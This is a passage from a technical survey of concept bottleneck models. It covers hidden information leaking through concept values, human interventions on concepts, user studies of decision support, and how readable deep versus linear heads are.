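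This overlap is much larger than chance would produce, since five units drawn at random from the hybrid's 522 would have an average of only 0.05 units in common with the other list. The new term makes the head give its largest weights to named concepts, and mostly to the same ones as in a non-leaky model. But the comparison does not measure how much the other weights matter together. If each of the five largest named contributions were 2 and each of the 500 unnamed contributions were 0.1 in size, the named ones would add up to 10, while the unnamed ones would add up to 50 if they all had the same sign. Even with random signs, the unnamed contributions would typically sum to around 2.2 in size, which is more than any single named contribution.

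Ranking by weight is also unreliable when units have different scales. The named values lie between 0 and 1, but the unnamed units have no such limits. Multiplying an unnamed unit's output by 10 and dividing its weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but lowers the unit's rank.

The accuracy figures suggest that the unnamed units matter a great deal. The hybrid is 25.7 percentage points more accurate than the non-leaky model. If the hybrid's named values alone would give only about the non-leaky model's accuracy, the unnamed units must change the answer for at least a quarter of the photographs.

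The paper does not report the summed contribution of the unnamed units, but the linear head makes it easy to compute. For a photograph where the model prefers species $a$ to the runner-up $b$, the contribution to that preference is

$$U(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{500} (w_{aj} - w_{bj})\,\big(r_j(x) - \bar{r}_j\big)$$

where $r_j(x)$ is the value of unnamed unit $j$ and $\bar{r}_j$ is its average over the training photographs. If $U(x)$ is larger than the lead of $a$ over $b$, then $a$ would lose that lead with average unnamed values. Setting all 500 units to their averages and counting how many answers change would give one figure for the whole model, much like the independence score of Debot and Marra. A low count would support the claim that the hybrid uses concepts as a non-leaky model does. A high count would mean that the five largest weights, however sensible, often do not explain the answer.

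An explanation could also display $U(x)$ on a separate line below the named concepts, to show readers how much of each decision those concepts do not account for. This is possible because the hybrid keeps its extra information in separate units (a side channel). When the extra information is inside the value for "black wings", as with the two gulls, an explanation can display only the combined value.

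## Changing a concept by hand, and what users gain from it

When a value such as "black wings" may carry hidden information, a reader can learn something about it from an intervention. The detector first estimates all the concept values. A person then chooses a set $S$ of concepts and supplies values $c_j$ for them, and the head computes a new answer from the mixed list:

$$\tilde{y} = f(\tilde{c}), \qquad \tilde{c}_j = \begin{cases} c_j & \text{if } j \in S \\ \hat{c}_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

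The detector does not run again after a user corrects a concept. So if a scratch on the x-ray caused errors in the values for both the bone spur and the joint space, correcting the bone spur leaves the joint space value wrong.

The supplied value has to be on the same scale as the head's usual inputs. For a head that takes probabilities or yes/no values, this is 1 or 0, and for the knee model it is the radiologist's grade, standardised in the same way as the training labels. A head that takes logits is harder to correct, because a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues therefore use the 95th percentile of that concept's logits over the training images for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no".

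Suppose these percentiles are 3 and -6 for "black wings", and the head gives the concept a weight of 0.5 for some species. If the detector outputs -1 and a person answers "yes", the logit rises to 3 and the score goes up by 2. But if the detector had already output 5, the same answer lowers the logit to 3 and the score by 1, even though the person is confirming a correct value. Rare concepts have another problem. The bird model includes attributes that only 10 of the 200 species have, which is about 5 percent of the photographs. For such an attribute, the 95th percentile lies near the border between birds with and without it, even if the detector ranks every photograph correctly. A "yes" then sets the logit lower than almost any real example would.

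Corrections helped the sequential and joint bird models less than the independent one, and Koh and colleagues suspected that the percentile rule was partly responsible. When they used probabilities as the input to a joint model's head instead, corrections worked better, but the model's error without corrections rose from 19.9 to 22.4 percent.

### Changing the estimate and changing the knee

If a radiologist sets "bone spur" to zero and the predicted severity falls, the radiologist learns how the model would grade an x-ray with those ten concept values, but not what would happen to the patient if a surgeon removed the spur. Koh and colleagues study only changes to the concept values in the model. Correcting a value can improve a prediction even when the concept does not cause the disease, as with swelling and arthritis.

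The two changes also differ because bodily signs tend to occur together. Most real knees without a spur also have a wider joint space, but the edit leaves the narrowing value unchanged. The edited list may describe a combination that hardly any training x-rays showed, so training gives little assurance that a deep head will produce a sensible answer for it.

### Corrections from an oracle

Koh and colleagues tested interventions with an oracle, a program that replaces the model's value for a concept with the human label. On knee x-rays, they first corrected each concept separately in a validation set and ranked the concepts by how much this helped. They then corrected concepts on the test x-rays in that order. Correcting two concepts lowered the error in predicted severity, which is scored from 0 to 3, from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

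The independent model had the lowest error once all ten concepts were corrected, although its error was slightly higher than the others' before any correction. Its head was trained on true concept labels, which it also receives after a correction.

The knee task favours this kind of test because the concepts nearly define the grade, so an oracle that supplies them supplies much of the answer. A radiologist who can supply the concepts can also grade the knee without the model. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist and the model might do better together than either would alone, but say that showing this would take careful human studies.

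Corrections can also make predictions worse. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with a $\lambda$ of 0.01, which weighted the answer much more heavily than the concepts, entering the true concept values slightly increased its error. The model's head had adapted to concept values that had drifted from their labels, so it was not calibrated for the true ones.

On bird photographs, the oracle answered questions about whole groups of concepts, so one answer about wing colour set every wing-colour unit at once. The model's accuracy improved substantially, but only after several answers, because Koh and colleagues asked about the groups in random order and many questions were irrelevant to the bird in the photograph. They describe the result as optimistic because the oracle never made a mistake and took its answers from the species table.

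Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, looked for better orders in which to correct concepts. Halving the bird model's error took 43 corrections in random order, but 12 when they started with the concepts whose estimated probabilities were closest to 0.5. When they corrected concepts in groups, it took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 when they started with the most uncertain groups.

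A value can be uncertain and still matter little to the answer. Shin and colleagues therefore also tried ranking each concept by how much its correction should change the prediction:

$$s_i = (1 - \hat{c}_i)\, \text{KL}\big(\hat{y}_{c_i = 0} \,\big\|\, \hat{y}\big) + \hat{c}_i\, \text{KL}\big(\hat{y}_{c_i = 1} \,\big\|\, \hat{y}\big)$$

Here $\hat{y}_{c_i = 0}$ is the prediction after setting concept $i$ to 0. In the earlier arthritis example, the values for bone spur (0.8) and hardened bone (0.2) are equally uncertain. But correcting hardened bone can move the score by at most 0.32, while setting the spur to 0 lowers it by 1.60, so a radiologist with time for one question should check the spur. This ranking worked best on a set of skin images, though it beat random order there by less than good orderings did on birds.

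### Linear heads and corrections

Koh and colleagues also replaced the knee model's three-layer head with a single linear layer. Task and concept accuracy before any correction stayed about the same, but corrections became less effective. They called this surprising and could not explain it. The difference appeared even with independent training, where both kinds of head learn from true labels, so a mismatch between the training values and the corrected ones can't be the cause.

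One possible explanation is that the detector's mistakes hide the difference between the heads until someone corrects them. Suppose severity is 1 if the joint space has narrowed on either side of the knee and 0 otherwise, and each side has narrowed in half of all knees, independently of the other. A nonlinear head can compute $a + b - ab$ from the two concept values, which is right in all four cases. The best linear head is $0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b$, which is off by 0.25 in every case. Now suppose the detector outputs 0.8 or 0.2 for each side, and these are the true probabilities that the side has narrowed.

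| Error in severity (RMSE) | Nonlinear head | Linear head |
|---|---|---|
| With the detector's estimates | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| With both sides corrected | 0 | 0.25 |

Before the corrections, most of the error comes from the detector, so the heads look equally good. Afterwards, only the linear head's own error remains. The knee results would fit this pattern if the grade depends mostly on the worse side of the knee, or on another combination that a weighted sum cannot express. A developer could check this by comparing the two heads on true concept labels alone.

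This result suggests that a linear head is not better in every respect. In the example, once one side has narrowed, changing the other from 0 to 1 should make no difference, but the linear head still raises the severity by 0.5. A reader can predict the effect of this correction exactly, even though the effect is wrong.

Bird species are a more favourable case for linear heads, because every species has a different row in the table of attributes. A linear head can give each species a weight of 1 for every attribute it has and -1 for every attribute it lacks. With suitable biases, the matching species then always gets the highest score when the concept values are correct, so a deep head could not do better.

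A more flexible head can also do worse. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a two-layer head was 73.5 percent accurate, compared with 74.3 percent for a linear one. With noisier concept labels, the gap widened, with accuracies of 47.4 and 50.3 percent, probably because the more flexible head fitted the noise. This preliminary comparison measured accuracy without any concept corrections, so it doesn't contradict the knee result.

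### What a successful correction proves

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, define a model's intervenability as the average drop in the loss when someone edits its concepts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) - L_Y\big(f(\tilde{c}),\, y\big) \,\big]$$

If intervening with true concept values gives a large positive result, the head uses those values in a way that improves its answers on average. The result is little evidence of the detector's quality, because an intervention overwrites the detector's output. Once someone has corrected every concept in an ordinary bottleneck, the detector no longer affects the answer. A model with an independently trained head and a detector that outputs random numbers would then have the same loss as a model with the same head and an excellent detector. The model with the random detector would get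 the better intervenability score because its loss was much higher before the intervention.

Another test is to set concepts to deliberately wrong values. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reasons that a model that bypasses its concepts to reach an answer should respond weakly to both true and false values. When every concept was wrong, a model called LDCBM lost more accuracy than a concept embedding model, whose vectors can carry unnamed information. This is evidence that LDCBM depends more on its concepts. But a model that gives "black wings" far too much weight would also lose a lot of accuracy, so a large drop does not show that a model uses the values sensibly.

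### Editing networks that have no concept layer

Laguna and colleagues also found a way to intervene on ordinary pretrained networks. They choose an intermediate layer with features $h$ and train a probe $q$ to predict the concepts from it, using a small set of images with concept labels. To make a correction, they search for new features that agree with the corrected concepts $\tilde{c}$ according to the probe but stay close to the old ones:

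$$h' = \arg\min_{\tilde{h}} \; \lambda\, L_C\big(q(\tilde{h}),\, \tilde{c}\big) + \lVert h - \tilde{h} \rVert$$

The rest of the network then computes a new answer from $h'$. A larger $\lambda$ makes the features follow the correction more closely, but it also moves them further from their original values.

Editing the concept changes the answer only if the later layers use the direction that the probe found. Suppose the features are (1, 2) and the probe adds them, so its logit for "fluid in the lungs" is 3. The smallest edit that changes this logit to -3 moves the features to (-2, -1). If the later layers compute $h_1 - h_2$, the score is -1 both before and after the edit. The network contains information about the concept that a person can edit, but its answer does not depend on that information.

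Something like this may have happened with chest x-rays. Laguna and colleagues trained networks to predict whether an x-ray shows any abnormal finding, with 13 specific labels as the concepts. A linear probe on the ordinary network identified these concepts about as well as a concept bottleneck did (average ROC-AUC of 0.743 versus 0.744), although the bottleneck did better on a measure that gives more weight to rare findings. But correcting the concepts in the ordinary network did not improve its answers. On animal photographs, where the attributes follow directly from the species, the same procedure improved the answers without any further training.

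Laguna and colleagues then trained the later layers to give the right answer from the edited features, leaving the earlier layers and the probe unchanged. After this training, corrections improved the chest x-ray network's answers. The network did better than the concept bottleneck both with corrections and without them, where its ROC-AUC was 0.808 compared with 0.765. On synthetic data, the training still worked with only 0.5 percent of the original labelled examples.

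The x-ray task makes it easy for corrections to help, since an x-ray with fluid in the lungs has an abnormal finding by definition. More importantly, the extra training changes the rule that the network uses. A doctor who corrects the retrained network learns how that network responds, which may have little to do with how the original network reached its answers.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* takes this further, using a network trained on bird photographs and 22 concepts, but without a loss for predicting the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 units in its second-to-last layer and applied the training term for benign leakage, which overwrites those units with the true concept values. After this training, the network became more accurate as the oracle supplied more concepts. The 22 units also came to resemble their concepts, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.81,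 well below the 0.94 of the paper's hybrid model, which had a concept loss.

The network received the concept labels as inputs during training rather than discovering the concepts by itself, so its last layer learned what a 1 or a 0 meant in each of the 22 places. When no labels are available, filling those places with similar values is a simple way to use what the layer learned. All the other, unnamed units in the layer still contribute to the answer.

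### Whether a responsive model is a readable one

Espinosa Zarlenga treats intervenability as a practical test of whether a model uses concepts correctly. The bird experiment supports a narrower reading, that it tests how the model uses the values someone supplies. Take a model with one named concept $c$ and a side channel $r(x)$:

$$s = 2c + r(x)$$

Switching $c$ from 0 to 1 always raises the score by 2, so the model responds exactly as expected to edits of $c$. But if $r(x)$ usually lies between -10 and 10, it determines most of the answers, and no edit to $c$ will show how $r(x)$ works.

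A deep head makes the rule harder to work out from edits, even without such a term. Twenty-two yes/no concepts have more than four million possible combinations, and changing each concept once on one photograph tests only 22 of them. The same edit could have the opposite effect on the next photograph, which cannot happen with a linear head. If the output responds to edits, it depends at least partly on the named concepts, but a person still needs a simple head and a way to account for any unnamed inputs to know the whole rule.

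### Predicting what a model will do

Unlike the oracle, which knows every label and has no decision of its own to make, people overlook wrong values, change right ones and disagree with the model's answer even after correcting it. What they gain also depends on their goal. A safety driver who learns that a car ignores cyclists can predict its behavior better without being able to repair it, and someone who repairs a model does not necessarily make better decisions with it.

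Researchers from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional tested the first of these aims in a September 2026 study in *Nature*. They added a module called the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) to an existing planner, the deep network that chooses the car's path. The module turns the planner's internal features into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", which the last part of the planner must use to choose the path. According to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained the module on 130 million labelled driving scenes.

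The researchers tested the system in a real car with a safety driver, on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a car that kept stopping near a traffic cone. The driver assumed that the cone was the reason, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. This intervention on the road, rather than on the model, ruled out the driver's explanation without any help from the display. The display then showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

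In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist each time, and the driver assumed that the planner had reacted to the cyclist. The concepts showed that the planner had in fact chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and that a separate emergency system had applied the brakes. The driver had been right to expect the car to stop each time, but the emergency system might not stop it in the next situation. The driver became more cautious around the cyclist.

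The researchers also ran larger online studies, in which non-experts predicted a car's behaviour in real situations recorded in Las Vegas. The explanations improved these predictions significantly, although MIT AeroAstro gives neither the size of the improvement nor the number of participants. The planner was an earlier experimental version with what Tomov calls "notable gaps", so the car often did surprising things that needed explaining. People might gain less from the same display in a car that makes fewer mistakes.

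### Repairing the rule

An intervention corrects one prediction but does not stop the model from repeating the mistake on the next image. Yuksekgonul and colleagues let people edit the weights of a linear head, which changes every later prediction. They set up nine tasks, each with five object classes, and in each task they paired one class with a misleading feature in the training photographs. For example, every training photograph of a keyboard also contained a cat, while the test photographs of keyboards did not.

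Thirty machine learning practitioners and researchers volunteered. For each task, they saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and removed those they thought would make the model generalise badly, which set their weights to zero. They did not know what the misleading object was and saw no accuracy figures until they had finished all nine tasks. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds.

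| Edit | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Same number of top-ten concepts removed at random | 60.4% |
| Concepts removed by participants | 71.9% |
| Best removals, chosen one at a time using test results | 74.0% |
| Head retrained on images like those in the test | 82.4% |

Each of the 30 participants improved the model on average over the nine tasks, and eight improved it in every task. Removing large weights at random made the model slightly worse, so the participants' choices mattered. Without any new images, they came close to the largest improvement that removing weights could achieve and got about half the improvement from retraining.

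Removing the misleading concept is not always enough. In a separate experiment, Yuksekgonul and colleagues set the weight of the known misleading concept to zero themselves, and accuracy rose only from 65.6 to 68.6 percent. When they also increased the remaining positive weights to compensate, it rose to 75.0 percent. Without a large weight for "cat", the class "keyboard" gets a lower score on every image where the "cat" unit is active, and other classes outscore it. The linear head makes this loss of score easy to diagnose and fix.

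The participants in the main study had favourable conditions, since each task contained a planted fault and the instructions asked them to look for concepts that could hinder generalisation. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), users did a similar job on post-hoc bottlenecks. They removed about the same number of concepts, but the repaired model depends a good deal on who repairs it, since their average agreement was only 51.4 percent on bird photographs and 44.8 percent on the collection that Yuksekgonul and colleagues had used.

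### Making better decisions

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested whether people make better decisions with a concept bottleneck than without one. In the first of two studies, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. This task was fairly familiar, but its concepts, such as "time pressure", were open to interpretation. In the second, 342 people had to tell apart two unfamiliar species of sparrow, and the concepts, such as "striped chest", were easy to see.

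Bogani and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group got no support, one saw only the model's answer, one saw the answer with its concepts, and one saw the answer with concepts that they could change. Each person classified ten items without learning whether the answers were right. The model, which had six concepts and an independently trained linear head, was right about eight of the ten.

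| Support | Emails, correct | Sparrows, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of support helped significantly, with no significant difference between them. On sparrows, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group without support, while the group that saw only the answer did not. The direct comparisons between the concept groups and the answer-only group were not significant, so these results do not establish that concepts are better than the answer alone.

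Seeing the concepts did help people avoid the model's mistakes, which matters for safety. On the emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts but couldn't change them were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the answer. The concepts probably gave them a reason to doubt the model.

The participants used the controls mostly as intended, but much less thoroughly than an oracle would. On emails, they changed 22 percent of the wrong concept values and 9 percent of the right ones. On sparrows, they changed 33 percent of the wrong values and 5 percent of the right ones, so they left two thirds of the mistakes alone even though the concepts were clearly visible. In each study, about a third of the people who could change concepts never did.

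People classified sparrows correctly 88 percent of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 79 percent when they had not. Excluding the people who never changed a concept raises the interactive group's accuracy to 86 percent, significantly higher than the answer-only group's 79 percent ($p = 0.049$). Bogani and colleagues conclude that interaction can improve decisions. But people who choose to use the controls may also be more attentive, and the answer-only group still includes its less attentive members. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because the same exclusion made no difference on emails. However, attention might matter more for unfamiliar birds than for emails, so the evidence that the controls themselves help remains weak.

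The sparrow study also tested the concepts under more favorable conditions than most applications would provide. Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six features were visible and checked the labels by hand. With the usual species-level labels, a person might "correct" the value for a sparrow's chest in a photograph taken from behind, where the chest isn't visible.

People who could change the concepts were more confident about their sparrow classifications than people without support. Those who used the controls rated the model lower on one of the eight trust questions, which asked whether it could do better than a novice. This could be a sensible reaction to seeing the model's mistakes, since it was wrong about one item in five.

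Specialists may use concepts differently, but there is little evidence so far. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 people with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each, with a model that diagnosed 70 percent of them correctly. Seven of the 12 made a total of 93 changes to concept values, 14 of which altered the model's diagnosis. In a second study, 104 people, most of them university staff or students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Concepts brought people's choices closer to the model's but did not significantly improve their accuracy, and some people came to trust the model when they should not have.

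Many of the changes in these studies were not corrections. Furby and colleagues counted a change as a correction if the person moved a concept once and set it close to 0 or 1. By that rule, 160 of the 243 changes in the blackjack study had other purposes, such as moving a slider back and forth to see what the model would do. The players could not have read this from the weights of the head, which was nonlinear in both studies. Furby and colleagues found that people needed several interactions to understand how the model decided. Bogani and colleagues object that the blackjack study had only 13 people per group and used continuous sliders for true-or-false concepts, which may have confused the players. The dermatology study had no group that worked without the concepts, so it cannot show whether they helped the specialists.

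## What stays readable when the detector and the head are both deep networks

The detector and the head in Koh and colleagues' knee model are both deep networks. The detector, a ResNet-18, turns the x-ray into values for ten concepts, and a three-layer head turns those values into a grade. A user sees ten numbers with medical names but cannot follow how the detector computed them or how the head uses them. How much the names explain depends on the three conditions for reading a prediction: each value must measure the concept it is named after, the reader must know how the head combines the values, and nothing else about the image may affect the prediction.

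### Four ways to pair a detector with a head

A detector is readable if a person can follow every step from the input to the concept value. Such detectors are common for tables of patient data, where a developer might define "high blood pressure" as a systolic reading above 140. The table below compares the four pairings of detector and head, assuming none has a side channel.

| Detector | Head | Values mean what their names say | Reader knows how values combine | Nothing else reaches the answer |
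|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Linear | By construction | By construction | By construction |
| Readable | Deep | By construction | Fails, unless someone can tabulate the head | By construction |
| Deep | Linear | Needs testing | By construction | Needs testing |
| Deep | Deep | Needs testing | Fails, unless someone can tabulate the head | Needs testing |

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes properties that hold by construction from those that need testing. A constraint in the architecture holds for every input, while training only encourages a constraint in the loss. A linear head is part of the architecture, so training cannot make its rule nonlinear. Concept labels act only through the loss, so a deep detector may depart from them on the next image, and a simpler head does not prevent this.

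*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes semantic opacity from causal opacity. A model is semantically opaque to a user if its decisions rest on features that have no meaning for that user, and causally opaque if the user cannot understand the structure of its decision process. Concept layers address semantic opacity, but a model whose detector and head are both deep networks can display familiar medical terms and still be causally opaque.

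Readable detectors for photographs hardly exist. A linear concept layer on a frozen backbone is not a readable detector, because the backbone is deep. If the head is also linear, the two layers merge into a single classifier, as Tapli and colleagues pointed out. Saralajew and colleagues' strict bird bottleneck comes closer because each concept value depends on a single small patch. A reader can tell where the evidence is, but not what in the patch produced the value.

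This restriction removed much of the information about the species from the concept values. A separate classifier could identify the species from an ordinary detector's concept values 72 percent of the time, but only 43 percent of the time from the patch-based detector's values. Training the patch-based detector on the species as well raised the 43 percent figure and lowered concept accuracy. Knowing where a value came from still did not establish what it meant, because the units for body, wing and tail concepts often relied on patches of the bird's head when the labels came from the species table.

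The same audit gives a reason to doubt ordinary deep detectors that score well. Crowdworkers' labels for individual photographs agreed with the species table on only about 82 percent of image-concept pairs, and on 84 percent of the pairs where the worker was certain. The detector of Koh and colleagues agreed with the table on about 97 percent. Some of the gap comes from the workers' mistakes, but much of it probably arises because the detector outputs what is typical of a species whether or not the photograph shows it.

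### A code that the names do not describe

A deep detector gives no proof that each value means what its label says, and a deep head doesn't show how it uses those values. If the two are trained together, a value labelled "black wings" can also come to carry information other than whether the wings are black, which the head learns to use.

One value is enough to show how such a code could look. Suppose the head has to choose between gulls A and B, and every value except "black wings" stays fixed. A linear head computes

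$$s = w\hat{c} + b$$

and chooses B when $s$ is positive. If it answers A at 0.51 and B at 0.58, the weight must be positive, so it also answers B at every higher value. A deep head has no such limit. Two hidden units are enough to compute

$$s = 4 - 100\,\text{ReLU}(\hat{c} - 0.57) - 100\,\text{ReLU}(0.57 - \hat{c})$$

which gives -2 at 0.51, 3 at 0.58 and -1 at 0.62. The answers are A, B and A again, although all three values mean "yes, black wings".

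With the linear head, a reader can see that higher values count towards B, and the very large weight needed to separate 0.51 from 0.58 is a warning sign. With the deep head, it makes no sense to ask whether black wings count for or against B. Correcting the value by hand would not expose the code either. The head answers A whether the value is set to 1 (a score of -39) or to 0 (a score of -53), so someone who tried both would conclude that wing colour makes no difference to the choice, even though this value decides it.

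The example shows that a deep head can do this, not that training usually produces it. It also makes linear heads look safer than they are. In joint training, the detector can learn to output values near 0.51 for all photographs of A and near 0.58 for all photographs of B, an order that a linear head can use. One value can separate many species this way. For example, if a linear head gives species A, B and C the scores 0, $100\hat{c} - 54.5$ and $200\hat{c} - 115$, the highest score belongs to A at 0.51, to B at 0.58 and to C at 0.62. A linear head can divide the value into as many ranges as there are species, though it cannot give one species two separate ranges.

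A linear head can also lead the detector to encode extra information in the concept scores, known as leakage, when the head is too simple for the true rule, as it was for the diagnosis that requires narrowing on exactly one side of the knee. Parisini and colleagues compared linear heads on tasks where the true rule was linear and tasks where it was not. In seven of nine classes of model, leakage was higher when the head was too simple, and giving the concept labels more weight in training generally did not compensate.

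As a remedy, Moreau and colleagues tested replacing a linear head with a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which uses learned curves in place of fixed weights. Accuracy stayed at about 98 percent, the leakage score for the task fell from 0.208 to 0.145, and the error in the concept values halved. Readers can plot the curves, so a head can be nonlinear and still readable.

### Writing a deep head out as a table

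A developer can find out everything a deep head does, even if its weights are unreadable, when it has few possible inputs. A head that receives ten yes/no concepts has only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible inputs, so the developer can run all of them and record the outputs in a table. To check whether a bone spur ever counts against arthritis, the developer compares the rows with and without a bone spur for each of the 512 settings of the other nine concepts.

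For the 112 bird attributes, the table would have

$$2^{112} \approx 5 \times 10^{33}$$

rows. A computer that filled in a billion rows per second would need more than $10^{17}$ years. The attributes do fall into 28 groups, such as wing colours. But even if a bird could have at most one attribute from each group, there could be up to $5^{28}$, or about $4 \times 10^{19}$, rows, which would take the same computer more than a thousand years. A linear head fixes the answer for every one of these patterns with 22,400 weights and 200 biases.

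Most of the patterns never occur in the bird dataset, which has 11,788 photographs and so can produce at most 11,788 patterns. A developer could easily tabulate the head's outputs for those. But the table would give little information about other patterns, which a correction or an unfamiliar bird could produce. The reader would then have no rule for predicting the head's output.

A complete table also requires hard, or discrete, values. The knee model's head takes ten continuous numbers, whose combinations can't all be listed. If a developer rounded each to one of four grades, the table would have $4^{10}$, or about a million, rows. A computer could fill it in within seconds, but it would be too long for a radiologist to read. Barbiero and colleagues separately require that a model combine concepts only in ways its user can reason about in limited time. A rule with a thousand conditions joined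 by "and" can be well defined and still be useless to a person. A table gives a deep head's full rule, but someone still has to find a short description of that rule, and one may not exist.

### What hard values, separate training and a narrow layer restore

Rounding the concept values to 0 or 1 removes any code inside a single value, since 0.51, 0.58 and 0.62 all become 1. Almudévar and colleagues describe this as an ad hoc information bottleneck, since each concept can then carry at most one bit. But *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that leakage still happens with yes/no values, in weaker form. Eight such values can give each of the 200 bird species its own pattern, so a code can still spread across several concepts.

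Ragkousis and Parbhoo write that in joint training the head can "shape" the concept probabilities to improve its own predictions, which it cannot do when the detector and the head are trained separately.

A deep head needs its concept inputs rounded to 0 or 1, as well as independent training. It is trained only on labels of 0 or 1, so its training doesn't determine how it responds to 0.58. A linear head's score must follow a straight line between its values at 0 and 1, while a deep head's score could vary in almost any way. Ragkousis and Parbhoo therefore start from a model with both hard concept values and independent training, and treat its rules as free of leakage.

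A narrow layer shortens the table of a deep head's outputs and gives a person fewer values to compare with the image. If the values are soft, it does little to limit hidden information. Ten values recorded to two decimal places have about $10^{20}$ possible combinations, and a flexible head may recover the backbone's features even from a layer much narrower than the feature vector.

With ten hard concepts and independent training, the reader loses fairly little when the head is a deep network. A developer can list the head's output for all 1,024 combinations of concepts, and the head has not learned to use extra information encoded in the detector's outputs. The detector still needs testing, as it would with a linear head. With 112 soft concepts and joint training, there are too many possible inputs to list, and the head may have learned to use such extra information. Designers still choose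 soft concepts and joint training because they tend to give more accurate answers, as they did in the bird task.

Mahinpei and colleagues suggest checking the concepts by comparing how well a head predicts the answer from soft values and from hard ones. If it does much better with soft values, the concepts may be irrelevant to the task, as "four" and "five" were for telling odd from even. Or they may be too coarse, in which case an expert could look at how the soft values vary and divide a concept into more useful parts. This test works with any kind of head.

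### Weights that change with every image

Some designs keep the weighted sum but let a deep network choose the weights afresh for each image. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed models of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the value of concept $i$ and $\theta_i(x)$ is its weight for this particular image. As with a linear head, the contributions add up exactly to the score, so a reader can check the arithmetic of any single prediction.

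Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that, without further constraints, a model whose concepts and weights both come from deep networks is no more interpretable than any other deep network. If one concept always has the value 1, its weight can be the output of an arbitrary network, and the weighted sum of concepts can then reproduce that network.

Both gulls have the value 1 for "black wings", but the weight network could give that concept a weight of 3 on one photograph and -3 on the other. The explanations would then present black wings as evidence for gull B in one case and against it in the other. The real difference between the gulls, perhaps the colour of the eye ring, would affect the answer through the weights. Weights computed from the image therefore act as a side channel, even though the display contains only concepts.

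To limit this, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a stability penalty to the loss:

$$L_\theta = \big\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_x^h(x) \big\rVert$$

The first term is how the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. In the second term, $J_x^h$ is how the concept values change, so the product is how the score would change if the weights stayed fixed. By the product rule, the terms differ by $h(x)^\top J_x^\theta(x)$, the part of the change due to changes in the weights. If the penalty is small, the model behaves almost like a linear one for images very close to $x$.

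The penalty is only a proxy for a stable explanation. Suppose two concepts both have the value 1 and their weights move from (2, 2) to (3, 1). The score stays at 4, so there is no penalty, but the explanation now weights the first concept three times as heavily as the second.

In the experiments, the stability penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. On handwritten digits, it fell from 99.1 percent without the penalty to 98.7 percent with the strongest penalty tried. On data about criminal reoffending, the model reached 82.0 percent, compared with 78.5 percent for logistic regression, which has fixed weights. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added faint noise to a digit, an ordinary network's prediction hardly changed, but the explanations several popular methods gave for it changed considerably. The self-explaining models' explanations were consistently more stable.

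These results support reading one prediction at a time. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that the model is simple locally but not globally, so a reader who understands the prediction for one x-ray cannot work out which weights the model will use for another. They also put most of the model's capacity into the unreadable network that chooses the weights. For digits, the model learned concepts that had no names, and a reader had to interpret each one from the training images that activated it most, such as digits with strong diagonal strokes.

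### A short list of rules

A designer can keep some of this flexibility and still let people inspect every rule by limiting the model to a short list. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, do this with $M$ fixed rules $t_1, \dots, t_M$, each of which maps concept values to an answer. (This is a different De Santis from the one who built concept layers out of sparse autoencoder features.) A separate network, the selector, looks at the image and gives each rule a probability:

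$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(m \mid x)\; p(y \mid \hat{c}, t_m)$$

In one model with input-dependent weights, the weight linking brown underparts to the crested auklet varied continuously around zero across photographs, whereas in a mixture of two linear rules it could take only two values. Two linear rules can also express a diagnosis that applies when exactly one side of the knee has narrowed. If the inner side has narrowed, the score is 0.5 minus the outer side's value; otherwise, it is the outer side's value minus 0.5.

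De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the selector is a black box. Because it reads the image, it is also a side channel, and Debot and Marra classify the selector of a similar model as one. If the selector picks a single rule, identical concept values can lead to at most $M$ different answers, which limits how much information it can pass on. But two rules are enough to separate two gulls with identical concepts. De Santis and colleagues found that adding rules restored accuracy when the concept list was incomplete. At least part of that improvement probably comes from unnamed information passing through the selector.

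De Santis and colleagues prove that enough linear rules can approximate any continuous function. If the function is also smooth, the error with $M$ rules and $n$ concepts is at most a constant times $M^{-2/n}$, where the constant depends on how sharply the function curves. Halving this bound takes 32 times as many rules with ten concepts, and about $7 \times 10^{16}$ times as many with 112. The bound describes the worst case, and the experiments used only one to five rules. Still, it suggests that a short list works because the task is fairly simple, not because short lists can express every function.

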